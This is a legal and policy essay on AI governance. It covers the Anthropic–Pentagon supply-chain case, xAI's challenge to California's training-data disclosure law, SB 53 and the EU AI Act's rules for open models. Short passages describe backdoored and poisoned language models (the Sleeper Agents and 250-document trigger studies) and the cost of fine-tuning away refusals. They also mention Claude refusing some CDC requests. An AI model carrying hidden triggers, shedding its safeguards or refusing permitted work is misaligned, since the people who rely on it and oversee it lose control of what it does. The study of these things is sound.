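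Researchers answer that attackers break the terms anyway, so the terms mainly deter people who care about following rules. Researchers also distrust a system in which the company being tested picks the testers. A researcher who depends on Anthropic for access has a reason not to embarrass it, and a confidentiality agreement can keep a serious flaw secret even after the company decides not to fix it.

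The hacking case is a good argument for checking who users are, but a weaker one for letting the company decide who gets access, because a university could check a researcher's identity and research plan just as well. The company could still block anyone who hadn't been independently vetted, and a rule giving it time to fix flaws before researchers publish them would remove much of the remaining danger. Independent vetting would be slow, though, and would probably favour people at well-known institutions, so Southen, a freelance artist, might not have qualified.

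### Anthropic's two limits on military use

A researcher has little bargaining power against an AI company. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has much more, but Anthropic tried to hold the department to its terms in 2026. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts.

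American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

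In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military AI platform, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

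Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

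On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. His department completed the paperwork on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

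### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, once in San Francisco and once in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue lets the department exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that the law was aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

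The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was distrust, much of which the department attributed in its memo to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

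The D.C. Circuit had already been more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the department two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

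The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. In the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

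The courts also differed over how plausible the danger was. Lin noted that the department and its contractors test every new Claude model and decide when to install it. But tests can miss hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Any supplier, including OpenAI or Google, could in principle do this to the Pentagon, so the danger justifies better testing of every model more than it justifies excluding one company that argued openly about its contract.

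On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and the court does not seem to have decided yet whether to rehear the case. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and the contractors' unrelated business.

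### Who should set the limits

The department's main argument is about accountability, since voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, whereas nobody elected Amodei. There is also a practical argument. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought more than the two restrictions. But a commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief on the government's side in Washington.

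This argument is strongest for weapons and much weaker for domestic surveillance, where officials normally have time to ask a judge or change suppliers.

Anthropic's best reply is that it knows its models' weaknesses better than the customer does, and that declining to sell something for a particular purpose is different from governing. "All lawful uses" also permits more than it may seem to. American agencies can buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine that data into profiles of millions of people. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite the directive.

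The department has a good case for choosing a supplier that accepts its terms, but a much weaker one for punishing a supplier that doesn't, since it could have let the contract lapse. A supplier's contract is also not a dependable safeguard for the public. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions during the talks, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A limit set by Congress would apply to every supplier, so it would still hold when the department changed suppliers.

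The size of the punishment matters for safety. Losing the $200 million agreement would have cost Anthropic about $100 million a year, but the company told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. That is Anthropic's own estimate, and Lin has since struck down the broadest restrictions. But another lab deciding whether to insist on a similar limit would have to consider the larger figure. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

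### When a provider can enforce its terms

On its ordinary service, Anthropic can detect harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes block them. When it discovered the hackers who had posed as security testers, it closed their accounts as it found them, over about ten days. It can't do this with Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't change the model or shut it down. These limits helped Anthropic in Lin's court because they showed that it could not sabotage an operation, but they also meant that it could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to the contract.

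A provider with more technical control can act even against a government. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had relied on the newspaper's reporting and its own business records, and had not looked at the customer's data. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before the cutoff.

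| Customer | What the provider can see | What the provider can do | How the customer can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with an ordinary Claude account | Requests and answers | Block requests or close the account | Open another account or use an open-weight model |
| An Israeli military unit on Microsoft's cloud | Business records, plus press reports | Switch off services | Move the data to another company |
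| The US Defense Department using Claude Gov | Almost nothing | Refuse to supply the next model, or sue | Buy from a rival, or exclude the supplier from defence work |

Anthropic would have some leverage if it refused to supply its next model, because a Claude model doesn't receive updates like ordinary software and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. A department that kept an old version would fall behind its rivals within months, but only if every other leading supplier also refused.

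Anthropic could instead train a limit into the model, where it would work without monitoring. Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners helped to resolve the problem. A refusal would be hard to call sabotage if the supplier had disclosed it and the department could test for it before installing the model. But the 2018 Act covers manipulation as well as sabotage, and the fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks persuaded the majority in Washington.

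## Mandatory disclosure and trade secrets: xAI's challenge to California

Trade secret law protects a company's secrets from thieves and rivals, but it is less clear how far it protects them from a state that wants them published. California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI, which was already suing OpenAI over allegedly stolen code, sued California three days before the law took effect. It argues that the state is taking its trade secrets without paying for them and forcing it to speak.

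### What developers must publish

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, covers anyone who builds or substantially changes a generative AI system for public use, including systems released as far back as 1 January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses at least twelve items. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI called some of these items trade secrets and said others would be trade secrets only if it had to give details.

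| What the summary must cover | Trade secret, according to xAI? |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets; how they serve the system's purpose; number of data points; types of data; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Yes |
| Whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information or aggregate consumer information; whether and why the developer cleaned them; whether it used synthetic data | Yes, if a bare yes or no is not enough |
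| Dates of collection and first use | No specific claim |

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial change if it materially alters what a system does. Cedar, the hypothetical start-up that fine-tuned a version of Llama on medical questions, would therefore have to describe its medical data. It probably would not have to find out what Meta had trained on, because the law covers data "used by the developer". The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which San Francisco used against the websites that made fake nude pictures.

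The summaries published so far reveal little. OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. xAI posted its own summary the day after it sued, and its groups are just as broad. If California accepts these summaries, the law will barely burden companies or inform the public. xAI says it fears that the state will demand more. The EU gives developers a template for the training-data summaries it requires, but AB 2013 does not define "dataset". Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) noted that the law neither exempts trade secrets from disclosure nor overrides their existing legal protection.

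### xAI's claims and the rulings so far

xAI says that its sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are valuable because rivals do not know them. Its motion gives the example of legal data. Many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also uses Justia or the Government Publishing Office may end up with a better model. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is treating material it got from others as its own. But xAI can claim a secret in its choice of sources without owning what they contain, because American law can protect an unusual combination of public information.

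Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused to suspend the law in an order dated 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI had standing to sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the takings claim too abstract. xAI had conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) explains that he ruled only on the complaint as xAI had written it. xAI could return with specific details, which courts often let companies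 file under seal.

xAI came closer on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them, and few laws that compel particular statements survive the courts' strictest test. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, such as facts about a product for sale. xAI relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

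Bernal thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because a summary helps people choose between models. The state therefore had to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought some consumers could probably use the information, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law goes too far. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, which is not enough for an injunction. He also rejected, for now, the claim that the law is unconstitutionally vague, noting that xAI's complaint used the word "dataset" without difficulty.

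He seems right to treat the summaries as commercial speech for most of the twelve items. Disclosing the size of a dataset states a fact about a product, unlike defining hate speech, which expresses a political opinion.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It added that xAI had not identified a single secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, takes California's side on commercial speech. So does a free speech organisation at Columbia University, whose position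 Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises: courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate facts about commercial products.

At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. California needs an answer because almost any fact about a product could help some customer. Its safest answer is that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions, but taking that position would make it harder for the state to demand details later. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November. The case before Bernal is on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

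### What Monsanto could expect

The leading case on disclosure and takings is about pesticides. To sell one, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. The company had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. It sued after Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the EPA release the data to the public and, under certain conditions, use it when considering rivals' applications to register similar products.

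The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that this protects trade secrets too. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each batch of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Was disclosure a taking? |
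|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the EPA could publish safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that it and the company agreed were trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, the government explicitly promised secrecy, and Monsanto submitted data on those terms. This gave Monsanto what the Court called a reasonable investment-backed expectation. The government could not defeat that expectation by later changing the rules unless it compensated Monsanto.

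Monsanto could cite only a general criminal law against officials disclosing trade secrets without authority to protect its earlier data. The Court held that this law did not guarantee confidentiality, because Congress could authorise disclosure later, and a company in a closely regulated industry should have known that it might. After 1978, Monsanto submitted safety data knowing that it could become public, in return for permission to sell its products. The Court found that this exchange was not a taking, provided that the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

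Taken to an extreme, this reasoning would let a state abolish any trade secret by announcing its plans in advance. The Court narrowed it in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had argued that by choosing to sell raisins, growers accepted the loss of part of their crop. The Court disagreed and described *Monsanto* as a case about a special benefit, permission to sell dangerous pesticides. xAI needs no licence to sell a chatbot, so it can compare itself to the raisin growers.

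California can answer with *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919), a case the Court cited in *Monsanto*, in which Kansas made syrup manufacturers list their ingredients on the label. Those manufacturers needed no special permission to sell syrup either. A general summary of training data looks much like a syrup label, but a detailed one would be more like the disclosures in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit stopped Massachusetts from making tobacco companies reveal each brand's ingredients.

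### Grok before and after the law

xAI began developing its models in March and April 2023 and released the first, Grok-1, to a limited public that November. California legislators did not introduce AB 2013 until 31 January 2024, so xAI had no notice of the duty when it built Grok-1. But California had not promised it secrecy either. xAI relies on state and federal trade secret statutes, which forbid others to misappropriate a secret but do not promise that no state will ever require its disclosure. Grok-1 therefore resembles the data that Monsanto submitted before 1972 more than the data it submitted under the government's promise.

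xAI's claim is still better than Monsanto's was for that early data, because xAI never gave its information to the government and AI was not a closely regulated industry in 2023. Even if a court agreed, the compensation might be small. A list of sources for a 2023 model is worth little to a rival in 2026 unless xAI still uses them.

If xAI starts training a model in 2026, it knows about the disclosure duty before it spends any money, so it can hardly claim that the law upset its expectations. Grok-3 and Grok-4 are harder cases. xAI released them in February and July 2025, after the governor had signed the law but before the first deadline, and some of their data probably dates from before the bill. Even a summary for a new model may reveal sources that xAI found years earlier.

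xAI's main takings argument would make these dates irrelevant. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access to their land, and it did so without weighing the farmers' expectations. xAI argues that forced disclosure likewise destroys its right to keep others out. But *Cedar Point* was about physical entry to land, while the Court in *Monsanto* did weigh expectations in deciding about trade secrets. Lower courts have to follow *Monsanto* until the Supreme Court overrules it.

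xAI might still have to disclose even if it wins its takings claim. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the trial judge should not have blocked the EPA, because the company could sue the federal government for compensation. This is a liability rule, which lets the government take the secret if it pays. xAI wants the stronger protection of a property rule and argues that California has provided no way to compensate it. If the state had to pay, it might prefer to ask for less detail.

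### Filing in confidence and redacting in public

A state can avoid much of this dispute by having developers file the details confidentially with a regulator. Rivals then learn nothing unless somebody leaks the filings, and officials can ask follow-up questions. But outside researchers can't see the details either, and the public has to rely on the regulator's expertise.

California already does this with some safety information under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013. The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times as many as were used to train Olmo 3, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models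 they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

Other documents under SB 53 are public. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

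A company can redact information without anyone's approval. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but would first need a reason to suspect one. Under the stricter pesticide law of 1972, the EPA had to agree that information was a trade secret, and if the agency disagreed, the company had to go to court to keep the information from the public.

Employees are the most likely to raise the alarm. SB 53 protects some of them when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. That goes further than federal trade secret law. But SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who selects training data may not qualify. The Act also does not protect disclosures to journalists.

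| Design | What rivals learn | What researchers and the public learn | Who checks what the developer holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Broad sources, rough sizes, dates | The same | The attorney general, probably through a lawsuit |
| Confidential filing | Nothing, barring leaks | Only what the regulator publishes | The regulator |
| SB 53's public documents | Safety procedures and test summaries, minus redactions | The same, plus a reason for each redaction | The developer, unless the attorney general steps in |
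| Pesticide law since 1978 | Safety data, but the EPA may not give it to multinational pesticide companies without consent | Safety data on request, but usually not manufacturing processes | The EPA |

Pesticide law also separates reading data from using it. Monsanto's competitors could learn from its safety studies, but for ten years they needed its consent to use studies of a new active ingredient to register their own products. For some years after that, they had to offer to pay for that use. Congress could impose these limits because every pesticide needs the EPA's approval. AI developers need no approval to train on a dataset, so once xAI names a useful public source, its rivals can use it immediately.

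### Which facts help outsiders find hazards

xAI argues that customers care how a model performs, not what it trained on. For safety this is often true. A test in which a model explains how to make nerve gas is better evidence of danger than any list of sources. But the sources can suggest where to look for a fault that the tests missed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. A high-level summary would never reveal 250 documents, though it might show that a developer relied heavily on websites that anyone can edit.

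CAIDP argues more specifically that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without disclosure outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it. The experiments with filtered biology data give the first claim some support. The closest requirement in AB 2013 is that developers say whether and why they cleaned their data, but "we removed harmful content" would probably satisfy it. To judge a filter, a researcher needs to know what it was meant to catch, how much got through and how the model then performed. A public list of the removed papers would show attackers what to read, so the list is better filed confidentially.

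Much of the rest of AB 2013 has little to do with dangerous capabilities. The answers about personal information matter for privacy. The number of data points and the purpose of each dataset mainly interest competitors. Copyright owners gain most from the answers about protected works and licences, but these only give them a place to start looking. In Popular AI's example, an illustrator may learn which dataset to check and when the developer collected it, but not whether it contains her drawing.

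California's AB 412, which legislators were again considering in June 2026, would go further by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often does not exist. Such a list would help copyright plaintiffs and, for the works it covered, safety researchers.

The test summaries under SB 53 are more useful for finding hazards. Outsiders can learn most from which dangerous abilities the developer looked for, how hard its testers tried to bring them out, and which safeguards failed. Little of this would help a rival build a better model. Criminals could use the exact wording of a successful jailbreak, but the Act lets developers redact text for public safety. A developer that withholds its failed tests as trade secrets would give the attorney general a good reason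 to ask for the full summary.

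## The EU AI Act: lighter duties for openly licensed models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires less paperwork from developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is among the most powerful. California, by contrast, requires the same summary of training data from every developer, whatever licence it uses.

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training Olmo 3 took about ten times that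 many operations. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### What an open licence removes

| Duty | Ordinary model | Openly licensed model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
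| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training, data, computing power and energy use, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Lawmakers waived this requirement for open models because anyone can already inspect their weights, architecture and instructions. But published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the last two paperwork duties remain.

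The data summary follows a Commission template, in which developers name their large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content (the top 10 per cent of domains, for a large company). OpenAI and xAI published much less in California. The Allen Institute can easily comply because it has already published Olmo's whole dataset. A company that trained on pirated books would find the summary much more awkward to publish, but an open licence doesn't exempt the company from doing so.

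Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The exemption for openly licensed models doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because someone who downloads the weights can see how a model is built but not whether it can help make a biological weapon. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards remove the risk. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

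Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, so the useful checks on an open-weight model come before release. Developers must estimate their computing needs before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office should therefore hear about a large open-weight model well before its release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

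### Which licences count as open

Under the guidelines, an open licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on similar terms. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to obtain a further licence. Developers may sell optional support, but they lose the exemption if they offer the model only on their own paid or advertising-funded platform.

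| Model | Licence term that matters | Open under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT: keep the notice and licence text | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0: keep the notices and mark changed files | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Display the model's name above a certain size | Probably, because this is a form of credit |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for larger businesses that sell access | No |
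| Llama 4 | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | No |

Llama's user limit is almost identical to one of the Commission's examples of a term that disqualifies a model from the lighter duties. Meta's list of prohibited uses might not have disqualified Llama on its own, because the Commission's guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. However, the list's ban on spam may not meet that test.

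The licence makes a difference only below 10²⁵ training operations. By the usual estimate (6 × weights × training tokens), R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, counting only the 37 billion weights it uses for each token. R1 therefore qualifies for the exemption, although it rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests when it came out. Llama 4 Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴, so it loses the exemption because of Meta's user limit. Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ and would not have qualified under any licence.

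The Open Source Initiative is stricter than the Commission because it rejects restrictions on particular uses, even for safety. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Olmo meets that standard, but R1 does not. Some open-source advocates want developers to publish the data itself, while Meta objected that no single definition fits AI.

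Supporters of the stricter standard argue that outsiders need the data to trace why a model behaves as it does. Opponents argue that few capable models would qualify, because many developers can't legally republish what they copied. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), treats openness as a matter of degree. The Act doesn't grade openness this way, so DeepSeek gets the same relief as the Allen Institute despite disclosing far less.

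### Who answers for a derivative

Under the Act, the company responsible for a model is its provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under the guidelines if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer called Fir trains a model with 400 billion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who trains it further becomes the provider of the new version only if the further training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $22 million at the rate for Olmo's pretraining. The new provider has to document only its own changes and data. But because Fir's model has systemic risk, the new version does too, and its provider must also take on the safety duties.

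If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing Fir used, the limit drops to a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations is therefore a provider only if it doesn't know Fir's figure.

Cursor probably exceeded the threshold with Composer 2. It says that about a quarter of the computing power used to train the model went into Moonshot's base, so Cursor used about three times as much as the base required, or nine times the threshold. Most modifiers stay far below the threshold. The table shows what some risky changes to Fir's model would take. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used 300 million tokens when they tried to restore filtered knowledge of biological weapons, and the other amounts are illustrative.

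| Change to Fir's model | Extra training | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it refusing harmful requests | 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% |
| Try to restore filtered knowledge | 300 million tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| Specialise it in finding software flaws | 30 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Become a provider | 4.2 trillion tokens | 10²⁵ | 100% |

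Even the third change would cost only about $160,000 at Olmo's rate. The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor guide to how much its abilities change. DeepSeek greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics by training it on R1's answers, and one pass through those answers would have taken less than 0.1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model.

The European Commission describes the one-third figure as "indicative". Its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle pursue someone who made a dangerous change that used little compute. In its FAQ, however, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers only above one third. A much lower limit would burden thousands of harmless projects, such as Cedar's medical model.

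Fir remains responsible when the changes are smaller. The guidelines say that duties transfer above the threshold because the original developer can't foresee the effects of such heavy retraining, which implies that it should foresee the effects of lighter retraining. Fir should therefore assume, when it decides whether to publish the weights, that somebody will remove the model's refusals. But if the original model has no systemic risk, nobody has to assess that danger. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model may not be covered, because the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

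Distillation leaves another gap, because the operations used to train the teacher model don't count towards the student's total. The developer must still count the operations used to generate any training data that it keeps private. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger, unreleased model that took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer can therefore put most of its computing into a private teacher and publish a student that stays below the threshold.

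A licence can also move duties from one company to another. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. Meta's exclusion of EU-based companies from Llama 4's image features may not be enough to shift its duties, because it still lets people in the EU use products built on those features.

### Copyright rules for models trained abroad

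The AI Act requires every provider, open or closed, to have a policy for finding and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from the EU's exception for text and data mining. According to a recital in the Act's non-binding preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place.

Suppose a publisher in Lyon opts out and an American company copies its articles on servers in Virginia. An American court might call that fair use, but the company would still have to respect the opt-out to offer the model in Europe. Without such a rule, developers could avoid European copyright by training elsewhere. Getty ran into this problem when it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain. European developers who honoured opt-outs would also have to compete with companies that had ignored them.

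Critics reply that copyright is territorial and European law doesn't govern copying in Virginia, so a policy of complying with European copyright law need not cover it. They add that a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack, and that the EU is in effect exporting its copyright rules to countries whose legislatures chose different ones. The objection about the recital is stronger than the one about exporting rules, and the Court of Justice would have to settle it. The EU already sets conditions for imported goods, and a company that dislikes them can stay out of the market. Staying out is harder for an open-weight developer, because anyone can download its model.

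The publisher gains less than the recital suggests. It can complain to the AI Office, but the Act doesn't entitle it to damages. The guidelines also don't require developers to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 if they can't undo what they did in training.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Older models, including R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small developer could therefore be fined up to €15 million, several times what Olmo cost to train.

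Just before these powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published the data summary or had not answered informal questions (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked some makers of advanced models how they prevent theft of their weights and what access they give outside testers. It did not name the companies.

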